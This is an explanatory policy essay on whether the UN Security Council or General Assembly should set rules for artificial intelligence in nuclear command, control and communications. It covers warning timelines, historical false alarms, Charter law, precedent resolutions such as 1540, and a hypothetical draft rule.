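# The UN Security Council and rules for artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control

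## Nuclear command and control, artificial intelligence and the UN bodies concerned

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, sensors, computers, links and procedures through which a government learns of a nuclear attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to its forces. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Some of them are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to their NC3. Cortino and Murphy (2026) point out in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that no legal framework binds any of them to keep a "human in the loop". States disagree over who, if anyone, should write such a rule. The candidates include two UN bodies, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

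The term "AI" is used loosely in this field. Automation in nuclear warning goes back to the 1950s, when the United States used large computers to process radar data on approaching bombers. By the 1970s, American satellites automatically recognised the heat of a missile's exhaust. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, count such rule-based programs as AI, alongside newer systems that learn patterns from data. A rule covering all AI in this sense would therefore apply to equipment that armed forces have relied on for decades.

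Most of what follows concerns the United States, because it publishes far more about its NC3 than other nuclear-armed states do. The US system faces two competing demands: the president's order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off without one.

### From detection to launch

According to a timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), American infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile about one minute after launch and send the data directly to several warning centres. Radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile in mid-flight. Fixed-rule programs identify the launch and the missile's path, and human operators validate the result. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, also uses a system named Pathfinder, which, according to Mishra and Reiner, merges data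 from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Participants in a workshop of the Federation of American Scientists (2025) broadly agreed that AI was already part of some NC3 systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing.

Officers must next assess whether the signals mean an attack. American practice calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). AI could compare many more readings than people can and help them rule out false alarms caused by space debris or reflected sunlight. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) follows the whole sequence through a hypothetical Russian first strike and sees early warning as one of the more promising uses of AI. He also warns that an adversary could poison the data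 that trains a model, and that a false positive could spread through allied networks. The new, larger fleets of warning satellites will produce data of varying quality, and many of the satellites will lack the formal nuclear certification of the present ones, so somebody will have to decide how much weight to give their readings.

If the warning still appears credible, the command centre in the Pentagon convenes a series of secure calls. A threat assessment conference examines the data, a missile attack conference brings in the president and the most senior commanders, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. The participants work from a script. AI could help here, mostly indirectly, because clearer warning data would leave time for a longer conversation among more people. But software that ranks incoming information for a command centre also affects what those people see, which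 Hays rates as a medium risk.

In the United States, only the president can decide to use nuclear weapons. A military aide carries a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes on a card and chooses from strike options that planners have prepared in advance or adapted to the crisis. AI could serve as decision support, meaning software that filters, summarises or recommends but gives no orders. It could simulate an adversary's reactions or suggest choices that advisers had missed. Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), fears that AI would instead give commanders under pressure a menu that leaves out creative alternatives, and that they would trust it too readily. Since 2022, the United States has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out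 the president's decision. Hays found that, as of January 2026, the country had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3.

Military staff then turn the president's choice into a short encrypted message and send it by several routes at once, including satellite links and very low frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines. AI could detect jamming or a cyberattack and reroute the message faster than an operator. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that US Air Force and Space Force officers have said they want this kind of help, along with faster decision-making. A less obvious risk is that automatic rerouting might cut a key official out of the chain and so shift authority to somebody else without anyone having chosen this.

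When crews receive a launch order, they check it against sealed codes, and two people must independently confirm it and act. Most American weapons also have electronic locks that open only on an authorised command. Software might help to verify codes or detect tampering, but the locks exist partly to slow a launch, and automation built for speed could remove that delay. Hays puts a strike without human authorisation in his highest category of risk, and predictive maintenance, equipment diagnostics and training simulators in his lowest.

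In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up human decision-making. He also spoke of opportunities to move towards adopting it in the nuclear systems architecture. In March 2026 his successor called AI "now integral" to the command's mission of analysing large streams of data, in a statement quoted in Kimball's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The phrase refers to the command's work in general, not to a particular stage of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that AI's role will grow first in early-warning sensors and decision support. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of sustaining and modernising American NC3 at $154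 billion for 2025 to 2034, though that sum covers aircraft, satellites and radars as well as software.

Much less is publicly known about the other states, so any body that set out to make a rule would have reasonable public information about only one country. For China, Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, had to rely largely on technical, media and industry reports, which point to AI in radars and early-warning platforms. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities that China is building for its nuclear forces. Indian official documents on military AI mostly leave out nuclear weapons, and Indian envoys have declined to discuss the connection between the two with Saalman. Kimball includes Russia among the states racing to bring AI into nuclear command, but gives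 no detail of its systems.

### How little time the decision gets

Much of AI's appeal in the early stages is its speed, because a president who wants to fire land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them in their silos has little time to decide. An intercontinental missile fired from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. Satellites take about one minute to detect the launch, and assessment might take another six, roughly what officers needed to dismiss a false alarm in 1979. The US missiles must also get clear before the warheads arrive. A 1975 RAND report, among the documents released by the National Security Archive (2019), put the time from the president's decision to the missiles' reaching high altitude at about seven minutes. By this rough estimate, the president would have to decide within sixteen minutes of the assessment.

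The president gets only part of the sixteen minutes, because staff have to find him, assemble the conference, describe the attack, set out the options and confirm his identity, and they need some margin for delay. Analysts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) estimate that he would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review his options and decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates that he would have two or three minutes at best to weigh his options.

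These figures depend on assumptions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, allows two minutes for launching land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. Its figure for land-based missiles would add five minutes to the sum above. Missiles fired from a submarine close to the coast could arrive within minutes, in which case the calculation would not hold. The deadline also depends partly on policy. A government willing to absorb a first strike and retaliate later, with submarines for example, does not have to decide before the warheads land, and the United States deliberately keeps its intentions unclear. If AI cut assessment from six minutes to two, the president would in principle gain four. Whether he would use them to deliberate, or planners would build a faster response around them, depends on people and procedures rather than on better sensors.

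### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD's headquarters showed a mass missile attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Somebody had fed a training exercise into the live warning system. The operators could not tell at first that the attack was not real, and they correctly began the alert procedures. According to the memoranda by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at other command centres noticed within a minute that something was wrong, because the satellites and radars, whose data they received directly, showed no sign of the missiles. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm in under six minutes, before anyone needed to call the missile attack conference that would have included the president. Fighter aircraft and the emergency command plane had already taken off.

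Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, and praised a design that put "human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". But the Soviet leadership complained to Washington of "extreme danger", and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, which covers this alarm and later ones in 1980, lists alert actions by American bomber and missile forces.

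The Soviet response to a false alarm in 1983 depended on one officer. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September, three weeks after the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, when the warning system reported an American launch and then more, five missiles in all. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), he doubted the warning because five missiles were far too few for a first strike, the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". He reported a false alarm to his superiors. A satellite had mistaken sunlight on the tops of clouds for a launch, and the program that should have filtered out such reflections had failed, as RFE/RL later reported.

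Popular accounts probably exaggerate when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Others along the chain would also have examined the warning, and only the top leadership could have acted on it. According to the research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command, and no missile would have left before the system detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even so, Chatham House explains that a preliminary command would have readied the chain of command for a launch order. It also took courage to contradict a system whose designers were proud that computers, not people, made the assessment.

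People caught the errors in different ways in the two cases. The American officers compared a false picture with independent data, which they could do only because the raw sensor feeds reached them by a separate path. A system that merges every sensor into one display may usually give a better picture, but it would weaken that check if the separate feeds disappeared. Petrov had some contrary evidence from radar, but he also drew on a general idea of what a real attack would look like, which the warning program could not use. Two successes do not establish how often people catch such errors, and researchers have since run experiments on people and on AI models in simulated crises to find out more.

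### The Security Council and the General Assembly

Governments have given military AI growing attention in both UN bodies since 2023, but Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) judge in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that many of the discussions are still exploratory. The two bodies differ in which states vote and in the effect of a vote.

The Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. An abstention does not count as a veto, so a resolution could pass with nine votes from elected members even if all five permanent members abstained. Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but the veto does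 not apply to them. Certain articles of the UN Charter allow the Council to adopt measures that bind every UN member. The Council can also debate a subject or make recommendations.

All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, each with one vote and none with a veto. On peace and security, the Assembly can discuss issues, request reports and make recommendations, but it cannot bind states. Its resolution 80/23 of December 2025, on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), is therefore a recommendation that the nuclear-armed states are legally free to ignore. A large majority in the Assembly can still show what most governments want.

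Four of the nine nuclear-armed states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, have no veto in the Security Council. They can vote on its resolutions only while serving as elected members, as Pakistan is in 2025 and 2026. The Council could in principle bind these four against their will, whereas the other five, as permanent members, could each veto a rule they disliked. A General Assembly rule would treat all nine states alike but would not be binding.

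Views on where a rule should come from fall into five groups:

- Supporters of a binding Council rule want the Security Council to require every state to keep human control over nuclear use.
- Others would have the Council debate the risks, monitor developments and advise governments, without imposing an obligation.
- Those who put the majority of states first look to the General Assembly, where no single government can block a text.
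- Kimball is among those who would begin with a formal commitment by the major nuclear-armed states themselves.
- Defenders of national policy consider each nuclear-armed state's own doctrine, law and safeguards sufficient, and see no need for an international rule.

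## The case for a binding Security Council rule

The Security Council can impose a duty on every UN member, including states that would not join a treaty. This matters for nuclear command because four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT): India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Supporters of a Council rule can draw a legal basis from six articles of the UN Charter and cite precedents from 2001 and 2004, when the Council imposed duties on all states rather than on a single country.

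### The route through the Charter

In Article 24 of the UN Charter, member states make the Security Council primarily responsible for keeping international peace and accept that it acts for them. The accidental or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon falls within that responsibility. The Council must respect the UN's purposes and principles, but these are broad. The International Court of Justice (1971), the UN's principal court, cited with approval a 1947 statement by the Secretary-General that these purposes and principles are the only limits on the Council's general powers.

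Article 26 of the UN Charter makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for "a system for the regulation of armaments", with the help of a Military Staff Committee made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff. The Council has never submitted such a plan. The committee reached deadlock in the late 1940s over what forces the UN should have. A separate UN commission on atomic energy, which reported to the Council, also failed in those years because Washington and Moscow could not agree whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Arms negotiations then moved to the General Assembly, to Geneva and to direct talks between the two powers. In November 2008 Costa Rica tried to revive the article with a Council debate. The debate produced a presidential statement, which all fifteen members must accept, but no plan. Even if revived, Article 26 would be a weak basis for a binding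 rule, because the Council would submit its plans to UN member states, which could decline them. Supporters can use the article mainly as evidence that the Charter's drafters regarded arms regulation as the Council's business.

The Council's power to bind states comes more securely from Chapter VII of the Charter. Under Article 39, the Council must first find that there has been aggression, a breach of the peace or at least a threat to it, and may then recommend or decide on measures. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council decides what counts as one. At a 1992 meeting of heads of state and government, its members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to international peace and security. Supporters of a binding rule on AI in NC3 would need the Council to make a comparable finding about the loss of human control over nuclear use.

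The Council can then choose measures under Article 41 that involve no armed force. These "may include" steps such as cutting trade, communications or diplomatic relations, and the Council has treated the list as open. It has ordered states to pass laws and set up controls as well as to impose sanctions. Article 2 of the Charter keeps the UN out of essentially domestic matters, and a government might object that the internal design of its command system is one of them. This limit does not apply to enforcement measures under Chapter VII, though lawyers could argue over whether a permanent safety duty counts as enforcement. The Council could also answer that a nuclear launch would kill people in other countries and so is hardly a domestic matter.

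Article 25 obliges UN members to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Article 103 gives obligations under the Charter priority over those under any other international agreement. In 1992, in the case over the Lockerbie airliner bombing, the Court held provisionally that this priority extends to Council decisions. A rule on NC3 would override little, since no known treaty entitles a state to automate a launch. Article 103 could matter, however, if two allies had agreed to connect their warning systems in a way the rule forbade.

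### "Decides" and "calls upon"

Much of a typical resolution creates no obligation. By convention, drafters write "decides" when they mean to bind and "calls upon" or "urges" when they mean to recommend. The International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia shows that these words don't always settle whether a provision is binding.

South Africa had governed Namibia under a mandate from the League of Nations. The General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966, but South Africa stayed. In 1970 the Council declared its presence illegal and called upon all states to avoid dealings with South Africa inconsistent with that declaration. The Council then asked the Court what legal consequences followed. Opponents argued that only enforcement measures under Chapter VII could bind states, and that the Council had in any case only urged states to act.

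The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments. It reasoned that Article 25 refers to the Council's decisions in general and stands outside Chapter VII. If the article covered only enforcement, it would also be superfluous, because Articles 48 and 49 already make enforcement decisions binding. The Court held that whether a resolution is binding depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and any other circumstances that help to establish its legal effect. On this test, it found two paragraphs of the 1970 resolution binding, including one that begins with "Calls upon". It gave weight to the preamble of an earlier resolution on Namibia, in which the Council had recalled members' obligations under Article 25. The Court added that the duty to comply extends to Council members that voted against a decision and to states that have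 no seat on the Council.

The opinion was advisory, and some governments never accepted that the Council can bind states outside Chapter VII. A drafter who wanted to leave no doubt that the rule was binding would therefore have the Council find a threat to the peace, invoke Chapter VII and use the word "decides".

A recent resolution uses much softer language on AI. On 7 December 2026 the Council adopted resolution 2840 on medical care in armed conflict by thirteen votes, with Russia and the United States abstaining. According to Xinhua's *UN Security Council adopts resolution on protection of medical care* (2026), the Council "demands" that warring parties respect medical facilities, but only "calls on" them to ensure that AI-enabled and autonomous systems do not undermine that protection. It "affirms" that complying with the law of armed conflict requires control and human judgement over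 lethal autonomous weapons. The resolution does not deal with nuclear weapons, and its verbs would make it hard to read a new obligation about AI into it.

### Two rules for every state

Until 2001 the Council mostly used Chapter VII against a particular country or armed group. On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it unanimously adopted resolution 1373. The Council described any act of international terrorism as a threat to peace and ordered every state, with no end date, to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. States had ninety days to report to a new committee of all fifteen Council members. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, points out that the Council drew on the text of a recent treaty against the financing of terrorism. The treaty was not yet in force, but governments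 had negotiated and adopted its wording, which gave the resolution political legitimacy.

Resolution 1540 of 2004 is a closer model because it concerns nuclear weapons. President George W. Bush had asked for it in September 2003, and the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan came to light during the negotiations. A Chatham House briefing on the resolution explains that the Council could set binding rules under Chapter VII because it had found that proliferation threatened peace. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) requires all states to refrain from supporting non-state actors that try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also adopt and enforce laws against such attempts, account for and physically protect sensitive materials, police their borders and control exports. A committee of all Council members was to follow progress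 for up to two years, and the Council called on states to send it a first report within six months.

The permanent members began negotiating the text among themselves in October 2003 and formally brought in the rest of the Council only in March 2004. Other governments and campaign groups had by then seen leaked or informally shared drafts. Several objections changed the text:

- China was the last permanent member to agree, and did so only after the others had dropped the word "interdict", which might have implied stopping ships by force. The final text speaks of "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking".
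- To meet the complaint that the Council was legislating, the sponsors left each state to choose its own laws "in accordance with their national procedures".
- States outside the NPT feared that the Council would bring them under it indirectly. The sponsors limited the references to treaties to the states that had joined them.
- Non-nuclear states wanted a mention of disarmament, which early drafts lacked. They obtained two references in the preamble.
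- The United States resisted a follow-up committee until two weeks before the vote. The sponsors first proposed a life of six months for it and then settled on two years.

Pakistan, an elected member at the time, obtained further changes. At the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), where all fifteen members voted in favour, its ambassador welcomed the word "henceforth" because it meant that the resolution did not cover past conduct. He also said that the sponsors had grouped the five paragraphs beginning with "decides" at Pakistan's request, and that only these were legally binding. Datan counts only the first three as imposing obligations on states. Under the Namibia test, a statement like Pakistan's would be one of the circumstances to consider.

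By the spring of 2005, 112 states had reported to the committee. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* records the first extension of the committee's mandate, in April 2006, and the Council has since extended it to 2032. So governments do cooperate with a general rule that the Council has imposed, but this rule requires them to keep dangerous weapons away from other people, which most already wanted to do. The Council also took care to leave the nuclear-armed states' own arsenals alone, deciding in the resolution's fifth paragraph that nothing in it would alter the rights and obligations of the parties to the NPT.

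### Orders about states' own arsenals

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear devices in May 1998. On 6 June the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1172, which demanded that they carry out no more tests. It also called upon them to stop developing nuclear weapons, refrain from deploying them and cease producing material for them. The Council did not invoke Chapter VII or impose sanctions. Neither state is known to have tested since, but India had announced a moratorium before the Council acted, so the resolution may have had little effect on testing. Both states ignored the other calls, and by most estimates each now has more than 150 warheads.

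The Council went further with North Korea in resolution 1718 of 14 October 2006, five days after its first nuclear test. Acting under Chapter VII and Article 41, the Council decided that North Korea must abandon its nuclear weapons in a complete, verifiable and irreversible manner, and it imposed an arms embargo and other sanctions. The vote was again unanimous. North Korea was determined to keep its weapons, and neither the clear, binding demand nor the sanctions made it give them up. It rejected the resolution the same day and tested five more devices between 2009 and 2017, while the Council added several more rounds of sanctions.

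A Council order worked better in Iraq. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Council required it to surrender its weapons of mass destruction, and international inspectors dismantled its nuclear programme over the following years. The inspectors had intrusive powers of access, and Iraq faced sanctions and the threat of renewed bombing. No nuclear-armed state would accept similar inspectors in its command centres.

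None of these countries had a veto. The Council has never ordered a permanent member to change its nuclear forces or how it commands them. It came nearest with resolution 1887 of 2009, which called upon the parties to the NPT to pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament, a duty they had already accepted in the treaty. A binding rule on human control would therefore be the first Council order to apply to the five permanent members' own nuclear weapons.

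### Turning resolution 1540 into a rule on AI

The draft in this table, which no state has proposed, follows resolution 1540 paragraph by paragraph to show what a supporter of a binding rule would have to write.

| Paragraph of 1540 | What the Council did in 2004 | A counterpart for AI in NC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Affirms that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens peace; invokes Chapter VII | Affirms that the loss of human control over nuclear use, and AI-enabled interference with NC3, threaten peace; invokes Chapter VII |
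| 1 | Decides that states shall not support non-state actors seeking such weapons | Decides that states shall not use AI to attack, deceive or disable another state's NC3, or help non-state actors to do so |
| 2 | Decides that states shall prohibit these activities in national law | Decides that states shall make such interference by non-state actors a crime |
| 3 | Decides that states shall set up controls over materials, borders and exports | Decides that any state controlling nuclear weapons shall ensure that only authorised people can decide on and order their use; it shall test software before putting it into service and give officers access to sensor data that no AI has filtered |
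| 4 | Decides to create a committee for up to two years; calls for reports within six months | Decides to create a similar committee; calls for reports on rules and procedures, without technical secrets |
| 5 | Decides that existing treaty rights and duties stay as they are | Decides the same, and adds that the resolution recognises no new nuclear-weapon state, requires no inspections and leaves the right of self-defence intact |
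| 6–7 | Calls for national control lists; invites offers of assistance | Calls for national lists of the steps that need a human decision; invites states to share safety methods |
| 8–10 | Calls for wider use of treaties, dialogue and cooperation | Calls for public declarations, talks among nuclear-armed states and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 11–12 | Expresses the intention to monitor; keeps the subject on the agenda | The same |

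The third paragraph causes most of the difficulty. In it, the Council would tell some governments how to run the most secret part of their own armed forces, whereas in 2004 it told governments to control what private people did with dangerous materials. The phrase "any state controlling nuclear weapons" is deliberately vague. If the Council named the nine states, it would seem to accept India and Pakistan as nuclear powers, although it recalled in resolution 1172 that neither can have that status under the NPT. It would also be regulating weapons it has ordered North Korea to abandon and acknowledging an arsenal that Israel has not confirmed.

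The paragraph limits who may decide and leaves the choice of software mostly open. A ban on all AI in NC3 could also cover the old rule-based programs that Mishra and Reiner count as AI. Drafters could borrow language for the preamble from resolution 80/23, in which the UN General Assembly expressed concern that AI-driven decision-making in these systems could reduce human control and oversight. Defining human control is a separate and harder problem.

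The fourth paragraph would produce less than its model in resolution 1540. The committee set up under that resolution in 2004 could compare a state's report with published laws and export rules, but much of the corresponding evidence on NC3 is secret. After voting for resolution 1540, Pakistan announced that it would accept no inspection of its nuclear assets and share no information that might harm its security programmes. The other nuclear-armed states would probably take the same position.

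### Protecting NC3 from others and keeping people in control

A negotiator could separate the draft's two kinds of duty. Paragraphs 1 and 2 protect a state's NC3 from outsiders, while paragraph 3 concerns what a state does with its own NC3. Pakistan's ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, asked the Council for both on 24 November 2026. He said that decisions on nuclear use must remain under human control and that states must never use AI systems to target NC3, according to Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026).

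The ban on interference by non-state actors would be the easiest part to agree on. Every nuclear-armed state would benefit if hackers and terrorists stayed out of its warning network, and none would have to reveal how the network operates. Resolution 1540 already provides a legal model. States without nuclear weapons would also have a role, because an attack could start from computers on their territory.

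A ban on interference by other states would also offer each government something in return for its restraint, but would be harder to accept. Military planners may want to blind an enemy's command system in a war, and some of the satellites and links that carry nuclear orders also serve conventional forces. Spying on a network can also look much like preparing to attack it. Such interference is still dangerous. Kimball, in Arms Control Today, warns that AI-guided weapons could strike nuclear-related infrastructure and provoke nuclear retaliation, and he writes that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan. India's air force has denied hitting a site rumoured to store nuclear weapons. Under a law adopted in 2022, North Korea would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. It is unclear from the law whether software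 or officers with standing orders would launch it. Either way, protecting a command system from attack would reduce one pressure to automate it.

Human control is probably the hardest rule to agree on as a legal duty, even though several nuclear-armed states have already endorsed it in political statements. Governments would have to accept that the Council may regulate their nuclear forces, and other states could then ask them to show that they comply. A sponsor who wanted a result soon would start with non-state actors and leave human control to a "calls upon" paragraph. Such a resolution would help against sabotage, but it would not oblige any state to keep a person in charge of a launch.

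### Who has asked for a Council rule

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has pressed the Council hardest. UN Geneva's *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* reports that in December 2024 he urged it to act decisively to establish international guardrails for AI and called the possible integration of AI with nuclear weapons particularly alarming. On 24 November 2026 he told the Council that adding AI to NC3 was "a recipe for catastrophe", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said that the Council had "a special duty" to prevent technological competition from destabilising international peace. For the near term, though, he asked for confidence-building measures and direct lines of communication. The legally binding instrument he proposed negotiating was on lethal autonomous weapons.

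Pakistan is an awkward ally for supporters of a Council rule because its ambassador said at the same debate that states should address the development and use of these technologies in forums with universal participation. His predecessor argued something similar in 2004. Cleobury (2023), in *Barriers to New Arms Control Regulation on AI*, comes closer to proposing a Council solution. He judges a comprehensive binding instrument unlikely and suggests that the main military users of AI first declare that humans will remain responsible for decisions, and that the Council then endorse their declarations in a resolution. Endorsement alone would not make the declarations law, which would depend on the resolution's wording and the rest of the Namibia test.

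Others want a binding rule made outside the Security Council. In September 2025 Dick Schoof, then prime minister of the Netherlands, urged UN members to sign a legally binding agreement to keep nuclear use under human control, according to WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025). The commitment Kimball proposes among the major nuclear-armed states would ideally be binding too. On 4 December 2026, 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons had appealed directly to the nuclear-armed states.

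No Council member is publicly known to have tabled a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, all Council members at the time, issued a joint statement on AI and international security on 31 December 2025. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, notes that they took no position on how to govern AI, and attributes their careful language to divisions among states over whether the Council should have a role in governing it. An informal expert group of the Council on technology first met on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group could help members draft a resolution but cannot impose one. A binding rule is therefore mainly a legal possibility, and no government is yet campaigning for it.

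### Law-making, threats and self-judgement

Pakistan voted for resolution 1540 but insisted that a body of fifteen states "cannot legislate for the world". It hoped that treaties would soon replace the Council's "exceptional responsibilities" under the resolution. Supporters of a new rule can reply that nothing in Articles 39 and 41 confines the Council to a single crisis, and that it has imposed general duties before without the system collapsing. In 2014, for example, it added to its terrorism rules by requiring every state to criminalise travel to join terrorist groups abroad. This reply is legally sound, but the political problem remains. The terrorism rule of 2001 drew on a negotiated treaty, and resolution 1540 supplemented treaties that most states had joined. A rule on AI in NC3 could draw only on non-binding texts such as resolution 80/23. The General Assembly's disarmament committee,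 the First Committee, approved that text by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, and both Russia and the United States opposed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Critics can also object that no specific threat exists. The Council acted in 2001 after the September 11 attacks and in 2004 amid reports that al-Qaeda was seeking nuclear weapons, but no AI system is publicly known to have brought a nuclear force close to launching. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* describes the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 as underdeveloped. Supporters would answer that the Council does not have to wait for a disaster, since it has treated proliferation in general as a threat. They could also point to the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, in which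 people caught errors that computers had passed on.

The Security Council could defend a narrow finding that software able to launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision threatens peace, because that possibility is grave enough to count as a threat under any ordinary meaning of the word. A finding that all AI in NC3 threatens peace would be much harder to defend, because some of it may help officers recognise a false alarm. The narrow finding might also be easier to adopt, because no permanent member admits to letting software make launch decisions or says it wants to. It would leave most present uses of AI in warning and decision support untouched.

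The most serious difficulty is that the permanent members would be judging themselves. Pakistan said in 2004 that the Council could not enforce the obligations of five members that kept nuclear weapons and held the veto. Formally, the five are not exempt, because Article 25 applies to every UN member. A permanent member that voted for a rule or abstained would be bound by it. It could not later cancel the rule alone, because repeal would need a new resolution, which any of the other four could veto.

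The rule would be hard to enforce against a permanent member, which could veto a finding that it had broken the rule. The Charter obliges parties to a dispute to abstain from certain votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. A committee modelled on the one created by resolution 1540 would not help much, since France explained in 2004 that the 1540 committee would take all its decisions unanimously. Other governments could still cite the rule in public, and officials in the permanent members' governments could cite it when arguing with colleagues who wanted more automation. The four nuclear-armed states without a veto could not block sanctions themselves, but an ally among the permanent members might.

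The NYU Center expects the permanent members that are developing military AI to resist its regulation. In September 2025 the American delegate, Michael Kratsios, told a Council meeting that his government would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Unless that position changes, the United States is more likely to tolerate a resolution against hackers and terrorists than one about its own command system.

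## The case for using the Council to debate, monitor and advise

The permanent members are unlikely to vote for orders about their own nuclear forces, so some researchers want the Security Council to make more use of its non-binding powers. Its members could hold regular briefings on AI, ask the nuclear-armed states about their safeguards and, after a dangerous incident, try to find out what went wrong. The NYU Center on International Cooperation makes the general argument in *Aware but Unwired*, its 2026 paper on the Council and AI. The paper mainly covers targeting, disinformation, cyberattacks and sanctions evasion, so its advice needs some adapting to apply to nuclear command.

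### Five gaps in the Council's work

The Center describes five gaps and proposes ways to narrow them:

- Members have no regular source of technical advice on the risks of AI. The Center recommends recurring briefings.
- They consider AI only now and then when they discuss a particular country. It should become a routine part of the analysis of each crisis.
- The Council's existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible when AI has contributed to harm. Its expert panels could do more to monitor violations that rely on technology.
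- Members have not worked out when a use of AI amounts to a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the UN Charter. The Center wants them to clarify this.
- The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work. It could use more AI tools in conflict prevention and peacekeeping, with safeguards.

For nuclear command, control and communications, technical briefings would probably help most, because few diplomats know how a warning system works. Members could also use Article 39 to say in advance what kind of automation they would regard as a threat. Discussions of individual countries would help less, because North Korea is the only nuclear-armed state whose arsenal the Council regularly considers, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions against it. Such a panel also could not easily trace an attack on a warning network, because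 the evidence would be secret.

The Center thinks a new subsidiary body or agenda item on AI is unlikely because the permanent members do not agree enough to create one. It thinks the Council lacks political will more than mechanisms, and that using AI in prevention and peacekeeping may be the least contested way to begin. This is realistic, but a Council that started there could spend years on translation software and ceasefire monitoring without discussing AI in nuclear command.

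The Stimson Center argues that interested members can monitor AI's effects on security without first settling the dispute over jurisdiction. It also warns that the Council will put its own future in doubt if it keeps overlooking new technology.

The Council has divided work with the General Assembly before, on small arms. Security Council Report, an independent research organisation that follows the Council, describes this in *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). Governments negotiated a programme against the illicit trade at a conference convened by the Assembly, while the Council dealt with the weapons in particular wars through embargoes and disarmament programmes. The Council first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and adopted its first resolution on them in 2013. This precedent is only partly encouraging for NC3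 because, even if the Assembly supplied the rules, the Council has no equivalent of an embargo or a peacekeeping mission for applying them inside a nuclear command centre.

### What each instrument needs

The table sets out the Council's lesser instruments, and one that belongs to the Secretary-General, roughly in rising order of weight.

| Instrument | What it allows | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
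| Arria-formula meeting | An informal discussion, often with outside experts | None beyond the members that convene it |
| "Any other business" | A closed discussion of an urgent matter, with no public record | Generally none; any member can raise a matter |
| Informal interactive dialogue | A closed exchange with officials or experts, led by the Council's president | In practice, usually no objection from other members |
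| Formal briefing or open debate | A public meeting with an official record | Nine votes if a member contests the agenda; no veto |
| Press statement | A short text for the media on members' behalf | All fifteen members |
| Presidential statement | An official document in the Council's name | All fifteen members |
| Informal expert group | Regular talks among members' specialists | No consensus; a few interested members can start one |
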